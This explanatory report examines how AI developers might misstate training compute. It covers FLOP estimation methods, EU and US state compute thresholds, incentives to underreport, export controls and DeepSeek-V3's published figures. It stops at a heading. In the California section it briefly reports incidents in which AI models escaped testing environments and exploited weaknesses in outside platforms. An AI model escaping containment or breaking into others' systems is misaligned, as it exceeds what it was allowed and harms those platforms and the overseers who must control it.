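# Why AI developers might understate, overstate or blur their training compute

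## What is a training compute figure, and how can it mislead?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training the largest language models takes more than 10^25 FLOP, which is ten trillion trillion.

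A training compute figure matters outside engineering because models with more training compute have tended to be more capable. Lawmakers use it to decide which models their rules cover. Investors and job candidates read it as a sign of a company's strength, and a competitor who knows both a model's compute and its abilities can work out how efficiently the developer trains models. A developer therefore has reasons to understate, overstate or blur the figure, and those reasons often conflict.

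FLOP is a total count of operations, like the distance on a car's odometer, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The abbreviations look so alike that careful readers mix them up. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, a legal summary of the European Union's rules, mistakes the total for a rate by defining training compute as a number of operations "per second".

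### Two ways to calculate it

A developer can work out training compute from the model or from the hardware. The calculation from the model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) derive the factor of six from the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four, bringing the total to six.

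Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, is a good test case because Meta published the inputs as well as the result. The Llama Team at Meta (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, give 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's figure is 3.8×10^25. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, and a fuller count by Erben and colleagues comes to 4.06×10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. If a model activates a tenth of its parameters and a reader enters all of them, the result will be ten times too high.

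The calculation from the hardware is:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts it at around 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. Meta reached 38 to 43 per cent on its H100 chips. NVIDIA, which makes the H100, gives its peak as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format Meta used to state its utilisation. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model. At 41 per cent utilisation, those hours yield about 4.5×10^25 FLOP, nearly a fifth more than the official figure. The hours may include work outside the main run or time lost to hardware failures. A reader who mistakenly used the H100's 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion would get 9×10^25 FLOP.

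Honest estimates of the same training run can differ considerably. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) accepts either method and allows an error of 30 per cent. Anyone who suspects a developer of deliberately misstating its figure has to show a larger gap than that.

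### What "compute" can refer to

Larger gaps come from what a speaker chooses to count. Meta's figure of 3.8×10^25 FLOP covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, in which developers tune the model to follow instructions and to reason. This omission once made little difference, because pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to a post Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Post-training takes up a larger share in reasoning models. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

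Most people who quote a compute figure mean the compute used in the final training run, which produces the released model. Some include post-training and others don't. Experts disagree about which other work to count, so one project can have several defensible totals. For example, developers often train on synthetic data, which another model has written. Epoch AI estimates that generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Developers also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The European Commission counts the generation of synthetic data unless the data are publicly accessible, and does not require developers to count the training of the teacher. Erben and colleagues would leave out most synthetic data. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*,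 would count nearly all the compute a developer uses on the project, including the teacher and discarded attempts.

R&D compute is broader still, covering all the compute a company uses to develop models, including experiments and models that it never releases. Before the main Llama run, Meta trained a series of small models, using between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, to decide how large the final one should be. The 3.8×10^25 FLOP figure excludes those runs. Each was tiny compared with the final run, but exploration as a whole takes substantial compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at between a tenth and a quarter of such spending at three companies.

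Compute capacity means the chips or electric power that a company has available. It sets a ceiling on training compute, but an outsider can infer little else from it. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 held 24,000 chips, but the 405B training run used at most 16,000 of them. Some capacity is not used for its owner's models. SpaceX, for example, rents out part of its data centres to customers including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

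A correct figure for one of these quantities can easily be mistaken for another, even when nobody intends to mislead. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Meta used 39.3 million chip-hours to train the 405B model, but that is the total for all three Llama 3.1 models. Applying the hardware formula to that total gives 5.7×10^25 FLOP, 50% more than Meta's figure. The article also said the model was trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta's preliminary experiments had suggested that amount for a slightly smaller model, but Meta did not use it.

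### Four ways to mislead

A developer that wants to mislead can do so in four ways, which one invented training run can illustrate. Suppose a company trains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 3.6×10^25 FLOP and post-training takes 0.9×10^25, so the final run totals 4.5×10^25 FLOP. The run uses 50,000 H100 chips for about 26 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Experiments and abandoned models bring the company's R&D compute for the year to 3×10^26 FLOP.

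The company can publish a false number, for instance 2×10^25 FLOP for the final run. This is the riskiest choice because the company's own records contradict it. Chip logs and token counts each provide a way to calculate the true total. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both calculations, since a wide gap between them could point to undercounting.

The developer can also publish a number that is true but selective. If it gives 3.6×10^25 FLOP to a reader who wants the whole final run, it understates its compute by a fifth. If it gives 3×10^26 to a reader who will compare the number with other companies' final runs, it overstates its compute almost sevenfold. Each number is accurate under the right label, but the developer can deceive readers by omitting the label or making it easy to miss. Casper and colleagues see a real case in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer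 reported direct costs of under $6 million. They object that this sum left out the cost of training the stronger model from which V3 had learned by distillation. A FLOP count can leave out that training too.

A vague statement can sound like a quantity but not convert into FLOP. The company might say it trained the model "on 50,000 H100s" without saying for how many days. Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months, so an informed reader would estimate between 1×10^26 and 2×10^26 FLOP, at least twice the true figure. A reader can't interpret a claim of "five times the compute of our last model" without the earlier figure, and a chart without units on its axis shows ratios at best.

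Finally, a company can release a model without giving its training compute in the documentation. A developer can also stop disclosing compute after having done so before. AI21 Labs disclosed 6×10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of what AI companies make public. Outsiders then have to estimate the compute, and the uncertainty is large. Epoch AI bases its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 on second-hand reports and classes it as speculative, which allows for the true value being up to 31 times higher or lower.

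A developer can understate or overstate its compute by giving false or selective numbers, and blur it by being vague or saying nothing. A vague statement can also bias outsiders' estimates in one direction, as the chip count does.

### Who is listening

Which of these a developer might choose depends on whom it is addressing.

| Audience | How the developer would like its compute to look | Why |
|---|---|---|
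| Regulators | Smaller | A model below a legal threshold carries fewer duties |
| Export-control officials | Smaller or unclear | A large run implies many advanced chips, and a company barred from buying them would have to explain where it got them |
| Investors | Larger for capacity and R&D, smaller for the cost of a single model | Scale suggests strength; a cheap model suggests efficiency |
| Recruits | Larger | Researchers want chips for their experiments |
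| Rivals | Unclear | Compute set beside performance reveals how efficiently the company trains |
| The public | Usually smaller | Energy use and emissions rise with compute, although a record-sized run can also help to sell a product |

The directions in the table come mostly from reasoning about incentives rather than from observed cases of misreporting. Casper and colleagues argue that loose counting rules would give developers a strong incentive to game the count they report to regulators. Developers can also have a reason to overstate their compute instead of understating it. Erben and colleagues warn that if regulators set the threshold in proportion to the largest known training runs, leading companies could disclose strategically to move it. A company that wanted a higher threshold would then gain from publishing a large figure.

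Rivals can react to a developer's growth in compute as well as learn from it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the possibility that companies would start to race if they saw a competitor suddenly put more compute into its internal AI research. The nearest evidence about reporting to the public concerns emissions. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) considers the objection that developers would underreport emissions to look responsible or avoid scrutiny, and cites research finding that corporate environmental reports are often incomplete and flattering. AI developers may or may not treat compute the same way.

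A motive to misreport is weak evidence of misreporting, because the table gives a motive for almost any figure. A developer might report a low figure to escape regulation, report a high one to impress investors, or withhold the figure to keep rivals guessing. Settling the question would require checking the figure itself, which outsiders can seldom do. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the regulatory regimes it reviews has an independent technical means of verifying reported training compute. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers may disclose selectively in the documents they publish with their models, and proposes third-party audits as one remedy.

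Companies can have mundane reasons for not disclosing their training compute. In 2024 the Transparency Index team began to ask companies for a standard report instead of searching for what they had already published, and several companies then revealed their training FLOP for the first time. Some of the earlier gaps may have existed only because nobody had asked for the information. Wan and colleagues also find that a company's score depends heavily on the effort it puts into answering.

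A developer can also tell different audiences different things without saying anything false. It can give a regulator the compute of the final run, show investors its R&D budget, describe its cluster to recruits and tell rivals nothing. Something close to this happened when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In their listing documents, they disclosed what they had spent on R&D compute but gave no matching total for the final runs, which Denain and Wu had to estimate model by model from other published details. The two sets of numbers differ widely but do not contradict each other. Two figures contradict each other only if they cover the same stages of the same model and differ by more than the choice of method can explain.

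## Do legal thresholds give developers a reason to report less compute?

A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a model or its developer is subject to legal requirements. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. Because the requirements start at a single number, a developer whose model is just above it could avoid them by reporting slightly less compute. Whether this is worth the risk depends on each law's requirements and penalties.

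### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest threshold, at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger large enough to affect the EU market or the public as a whole. Most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the training compute, whatever the model's size. Above the threshold, a provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Crossing the threshold adds even more duties for developers of open-source models, because the Act exempts them from the documentation requirement only below it.

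When it notifies the Commission, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on grounds such as its abilities or number of users, so reporting a low figure does not guarantee that a model will avoid that classification.

The EU duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading information in reply to a formal request.

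California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to "frontier models", those trained with more compute than that. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. It also covers a developer that has only started a run it intends to take past the threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. "Large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and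 send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it does not require the developer to publish its training compute. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a false compute figure would break that rule only if it misled people about the risk. A large developer that wrongly treated its model as exempt would more plainly break the law by failing to publish the required documents. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The act sets no civil penalty for a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million.

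New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's compute and revenue thresholds and most of its duties. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. The statement must identify the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the state office in charge can require more. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

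Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law follows the same template and has the same penalties as New York's, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The rest of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

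| Law | Compute line | Line for the heaviest duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The same | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027 |
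| Illinois | As in California | Revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 |

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The order required companies to inform the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The state laws use the same threshold but impose different duties.

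### California's plan to lower its line

California began to reconsider SB 53 before the law was a year old. On 18 November 2026 the state published a review that recommends much stricter rules. Under the proposals listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

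The governor's announcement links the review to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. It does not say how many of those incidents fell outside SB 53, or attribute any gap to the 10^26 threshold. The law's text suggests two possible gaps. First, developers must report incidents involving frontier models but are only encouraged to report those involving smaller models. Second, the incident must be severe. Theft of a model's parameters, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the incident could therefore go unreported, however much compute was used to train the model.

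The severity test seems the more likely reason the best-known incident may not have been reportable. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls it unclear whether any incident of the past year met the reporting threshold, including an attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) noted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts already put recent OpenAI models above 10^26 FLOP. If the model involved in the attack was that large, only the severity test could have exempted the incident from reporting.

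On 7 December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would change both tests. It would widen the definition of a reportable incident, cut the deadline to 24 hours, and place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers. It would also lower the compute line to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB*, a newsletter's reading of the bill (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic had proposed a 10^25 line, and David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to it.

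AB 1 would also replace the revenue test for large developers with a spending test, applying its strongest duties to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. By a rough calculation, a run of 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 7 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A company that spent its whole $100 million on compute would have $10 million to $25 million for final training runs, based on Denain and Wu's estimate of their share. That would be enough for one model of roughly 0.7 to 1.8×10^25 FLOP. A small developer near either the compute threshold or the spending threshold would therefore often be near both, and could gain from trimming its FLOP count or its R&D budget.

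### The jump in cost at the line

If the cost of regulation rose smoothly with compute, reporting 10 per cent less would save a developer about 10 per cent of that cost. At a threshold the cost jumps. A developer at 0.99×10^25 FLOP has none of the EU's systemic-risk duties and one at 1.01×10^25 has all of them. Beyond that point the duties hardly change, so a developer at 5×10^25 would save about as much by escaping as one at 1.1×10^25. It would have to hide far more compute to do so:

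share that must go unreported = 1 − threshold / actual compute

At 1.1×10^25 FLOP the share is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. It reaches 80 per cent at 5×10^25.

| Actual compute, against a 10^25 line | Share that must go unreported | What could produce a gap of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1×10^25 | 9% | An ordinary difference between methods of calculation |
| 1.2×10^25 | 17% | Omitting reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek's R1-Zero |
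| 1.4×10^25 | 29% | Nearly the whole error of 30% that the Commission allows |
| 2×10^25 | 50% | Several large omissions together |
| 5×10^25 | 80% | A false number |

A developer whose training compute is just above a legal threshold might not need to lie to report a figure below it. It could calculate its compute both from the model and from the hardware, and report the lower result. The two methods usually differ enough that a regulator who saw only the lower figure would have little reason to object and would struggle to prove deliberate understatement.

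The law settles some choices about what to count. SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so a developer that left it out in California would be miscounting. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, which the European Commission counts if the data are private. Suppose a company uses 9×10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 2.25×10^25 to generate private training data. By the Commission's method, the total is about 1.13×10^26. Under a narrow reading of SB 53, the company could report 9×10^25 without misreporting anything, and the model would fall below the law's 10^26 threshold for a frontier model.

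These choices can't bring a model under a threshold if its training compute is several times higher. The hypothetical company in the previous section, whose final run took 4.5×10^25 FLOP, would have to leave out 78 per cent of that compute to report a figure below the EU's threshold. Its chip logs would record more than four times the compute it had reported.

Some developers would gain little by underreporting compute, even for a model just above the legal threshold. In California, a company with revenue below $500 million would avoid only the short transparency report and incident reporting. A large developer that has one model far above 10^26 FLOP must maintain a safety framework whatever it reports about its next model. It could still avoid the transparency report, the accompanying risk assessment and the duty to report incidents for that next model, because these depend on whether the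 particular model is over the threshold. The motive is strongest for a company with high revenue whose largest model is slightly over the threshold.

### Weighing the saving against the risk

The decision to misreport can be written as a simple bet. Let D be the cost of the duties, F the additional loss if the developer is caught, and p the chance of being caught. A developer that escapes detection saves D. One that is caught has to carry out the duties anyway and loses F as well. Misreporting pays on average when:

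(1 − p) × D > p × F, which is the same as p < D / (D + F)

The statutes do not specify what the duties cost, so any value for D is an assumption. If the duties cost a company $5 million a year and it faced a single California penalty of $1 million, misreporting would pay as long as the chance of being caught was below 83 per cent. A missing framework, a missing transparency report and an unreported incident could each count as a violation, and ten violations at the maximum penalty would lower that figure to 33 per cent. In the EU, a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined about $300 million, in which case misreporting would pay only if the chance of being caught was below 1.6 per cent.

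By this arithmetic, California's fines are too small to deter a wealthy company, while the EU's could deter one even if violations were rarely detected. But these are maximum fines, and a regulator may impose much less, particularly if the developer can present the gap between reported and actual compute as a difference in method.

For the leading companies, the true value of D may be low. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A developer can also meet the transparency requirement with the system card or model card it would have released anyway. The remaining costs come from legal review, meeting deadlines and being bound by promises that used to be voluntary. Being bound could be expensive, since a company can now be fined for departing from its own framework. A developer without a safety team would pay more because it would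 have to start from nothing.

Complying with the newer rules takes more than paperwork. An auditor in Illinois will need access to records and staff every year, and the evaluators proposed in AB 1 would work inside the company. Delay may be the largest expense, because if a required assessment held up a release by a month, the lost sales could be many times the cost of the assessment. AB 1 would make delay more likely by requiring developers to assess frontier models before internal use as well as before release.

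A company that underreports its compute also risks damaging its reputation. Training a large model involves many people who know roughly how many chips it used and for how long, and any of them could reveal it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation, and large developers must give those staff an anonymous way to report one internally. Exposure would also cast doubt on the company's other statements about safety, which it may need customers and governments to believe. The damage would probably exceed $1 million for any company with more than $500 million in revenue.

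The way New York funds its regulator could make underreporting more likely to be exposed. The state divides the cost among the large frontier developers, so when one company avoids that classification, the others pay more. If five companies shared a cost of $5 million, each would pay $1 million. If one of them avoided classification, the other four would each pay $1.25 million. The increase is too small to start a dispute by itself, but it gives rivals another reason to ask why a competitor isn't paying.

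### Lawful ways to avoid the duties

A developer that wants to avoid regulation can simply use less compute. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes critics' worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff", which could lead companies to stop just short of 10^26 FLOP or organise themselves to stay under the revenue threshold. Splitting up a company would achieve little, because the law adds together the revenue of affiliates, but stopping a training run early would work. Similarly, a developer planning a run of 1.1×10^25 FLOP could get under the EU's 10^25 threshold by cutting its training data by about 9 per cent and accepting a slightly weaker model.

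Developers give up the least by training less in the same cases where understatement is easiest to hide. A developer that plans ahead has little reason to report a falsely low figure when it can use less compute instead. An excess of models just under a threshold, known as bunching, would therefore be weak evidence of misreporting, because honest developers might also choose to stop there.

A company that plans to stay below a threshold may still cross it, because both the EU and California count training that takes place after the original run. It might finish pre-training below the threshold and then find that its model needs more reinforcement learning than expected. It can't undo the compute it has already used, so it must either stop improving the model or cross the threshold. The temptation to understate is greatest once it has crossed, because training less is no longer an option.

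In the EU, a provider can also contest the classification, but it has to notify the Commission that its model has passed the compute threshold and argue that the model isn't dangerous. This helps a developer whose model used a lot of compute but has narrow or modest abilities, but it does little for the developer of a leading model, whose marketing would contradict the argument. SB 53 has no equivalent procedure. Companies decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and the National Law Review advises developers to carry out a "threshold analysis" to find out.

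Lobbying offers developers the largest savings, more than a false compute figure could, because it changes the rules for every model they train. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53, the bill's supporters dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold to address opposition. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe parts of the industry as lobbying hard against New York's RAISE Act, and the final amendment to that act gave developers even more. It cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with a revenue-based one.

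SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, which will give the companies regular chances to argue over them again. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make.

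### Do the thresholds affect reporting at all?

There is a good case that legal thresholds give developers little reason to report less compute. The companies with the most compute are too large and well known to pass as small developers, and they already do most of what the state laws require. The Daily Herald reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, including its annual audits. A company that expected to hide from a law would have little reason to support it. The state laws also don't require developers to publish a FLOP figure, so there is no official number to falsify. A developer near a threshold also has legal options that are safer than lying.

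Support for the bill is weaker evidence than it looks. A company may back a law because it can easily afford to comply and its smaller rivals can't, or because it prefers a mild law to a strict one. Its support also doesn't show how it will count a particular model's compute two years later.

Not all leading models are far above the threshold. In October 2025, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek's latest models did not, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models. Anthropic has since said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. For a company with models on both sides of the threshold, it determines which models need a transparency report and which incidents the company must disclose.

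Because there is no official figure, a developer that wanted to avoid SB 53 would conclude privately that its model was under 10^26 FLOP and publish nothing. Outsiders would see a model without a transparency report and could not tell whether the developer had counted honestly, counted narrowly or ignored the law. California's threshold therefore encourages developers to blur their compute rather than publish a low number, and a search for false figures would not detect this.

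Developers have a more direct motive to understate compute in the EU. The threshold is lower, the duties above it are heavier, and the technical documentation has to state the compute. Larger fines partly offset this motive. The developers most likely to be tempted are those whose first model above the threshold is only slightly over 10^25 FLOP, because the duties are new to them and they would have to leave out only a little compute to fall below it.

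AB 1 would bring the same developers within reach of California's law by lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. At present, a company whose model used 1.1×10^26 FLOP can escape SB 53 by leaving only 9 per cent of that compute out of its count. Under AB 1 it would have to leave out 91 per cent, which is more than narrow counting could achieve. A company whose model used 1.1×10^25 FLOP has no reason to understate its compute to California now, but it would gain one because it would be just above the new threshold. That reason would be weaker if the company spent less than $100 million a year on research and development, because the bill's strongest duties would not apply to it anyway.

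## Do export controls give developers a reason to hide chips and compute?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. This gives those companies a reason to hide their compute, because a compute figure implies a number of chips, and a company that can't freely buy the chips may have to explain how it got them. This reason is separate from any safety law and applies at any amount of compute.

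The hardware formula shows how the number of chips grows. Meta's H100s averaged about 3.4×10^14 FLOP per second on Llama 3.1 405B. At that speed, a 60-day training run would need:

| Training compute | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 3.3×10^24 FLOP | About 1,900 |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 5,700 |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 57,000 |

A small Chinese company could plausibly say that it bought 1,900 chips before the controls covered them, but it would struggle to say the same of 57,000. Reporting 10 per cent less compute leaves it with 10 per cent fewer chips to explain, so it has a reason to understate however much compute it used, whereas a legal threshold gives a reason mainly to developers just above it.

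For a Chinese developer, naming the chip it used can be riskier than disclosing how much compute it used. If it said it had trained even a tiny model on Blackwells, the NVIDIA generation after the H100, it would invite questions, because exporting them to China requires a US licence. A company can legally hold restricted chips that it bought before the controls or under a licence, but the developer would have to show this, and its supplier could face questions too.

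### The rules at the end of 2026

The controls date from October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, has since widened them unevenly, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). NVIDIA designed the H800 chip for the Chinese market to comply with the first version of the controls. It matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has slower connections between chips. The United States extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023, but a company that bought H800s before then owns them lawfully. This makes the H800 one of the safest advanced chips for a Chinese developer to report using.

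Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In June 2026, US officials worried that Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries, and issued guidance to close the gap (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*).

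Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, restricts this. Suppliers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies from the embargoed countries. Data centres that were already providing this computing power have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts American companies that meet reporting conditions.

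"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold, or about 330 Blackwell B200s, which are more than twice as fast. The threshold applies to the total capacity of the chips a customer can access, regardless of how much training the customer does on them. Chips at different sites are counted together if the sites work as one network.

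The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, gives some companies another reason to be vague. A company that rents chips for both recommendations and AI training would benefit if outsiders couldn't tell how it divides the chips between the two.

Sellers and data centre operators bear most of the legal burden, including a duty to investigate their customers. If a developer publishes details of a large training run, the operator of its data centre can hardly claim not to have known about it. BIS also threatens to put foreign companies involved in evasion on its Entity List, a list of organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. A developer that publishes too much could therefore lose its supplier even if nobody penalises the developer itself. Companies that rented chips before November have a further worry, because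 Morrison Foerster's lawyers find that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of those earlier arrangements.

In May 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was taking place, as Caro (2026) recounts in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*. Because NVIDIA is the largest seller of these chips, his change of position makes an unexplained cluster look more suspicious.

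### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave an unusually detailed account of its compute when it released an open-weight model called V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and broke down the cost by stage:

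| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The dollar figures come from multiplying the hours by an assumed rental price. They are not what DeepSeek paid for chips, electricity or staff.

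The published details allow a check of the hours against the model:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the training compute by the total chip-hours gives about 3.3×10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, or 3.4×10^14 counting only the pre-training hours. That is about 35 per cent of the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the work in an 8-bit format. The chip's peak is twice as high in that format, so utilisation measured against it was nearer 17 per cent, and neither rate requires extraordinary engineering.

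Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's V3 and about 11 times as much compute, so the two companies' chips did roughly the same work per hour. V3 needed fewer chip-hours almost entirely because of its design. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses 405 billion, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text. A reader can therefore explain V3's low chip-hour count without assuming hidden chips. The design can still be an achievement, since DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of leading closed models.

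The check limits how far DeepSeek could have understated its hours. If the true number were twice as high, each chip would have averaged only 17 per cent of its 16-bit peak, well below the usual 30 to 50 per cent. Outsiders can confirm the parameter count because the weights are public, but they can't confirm the number of tokens. The consistency of the figures makes a careless falsehood unlikely, but a company that halved both its reported tokens and its reported hours would produce figures that agree just as well.

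DeepSeek stated directly after the total that it covers only the "official training" of V3. The total excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove part of a system to see its effect. But the summary at the start of the document gives 2.788 million hours for the "full training" without mentioning the exclusion.

Many readers treated the $5.6 million as the cost of building DeepSeek's technology. On 27 January 2025, after the company's next model, R1, had drawn worldwide attention, NVIDIA's shares fell 17 per cent and it lost almost $600 billion in market value. Investors feared that strong AI would need far fewer chips than they had expected. Comparing $5.6 million with an American company's yearly budget could easily suggest this, but that compares one final training run with an entire business. DeepSeek had labelled the figure properly, but it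 still misled people once they repeated it without the label.

### How many chips did it have?

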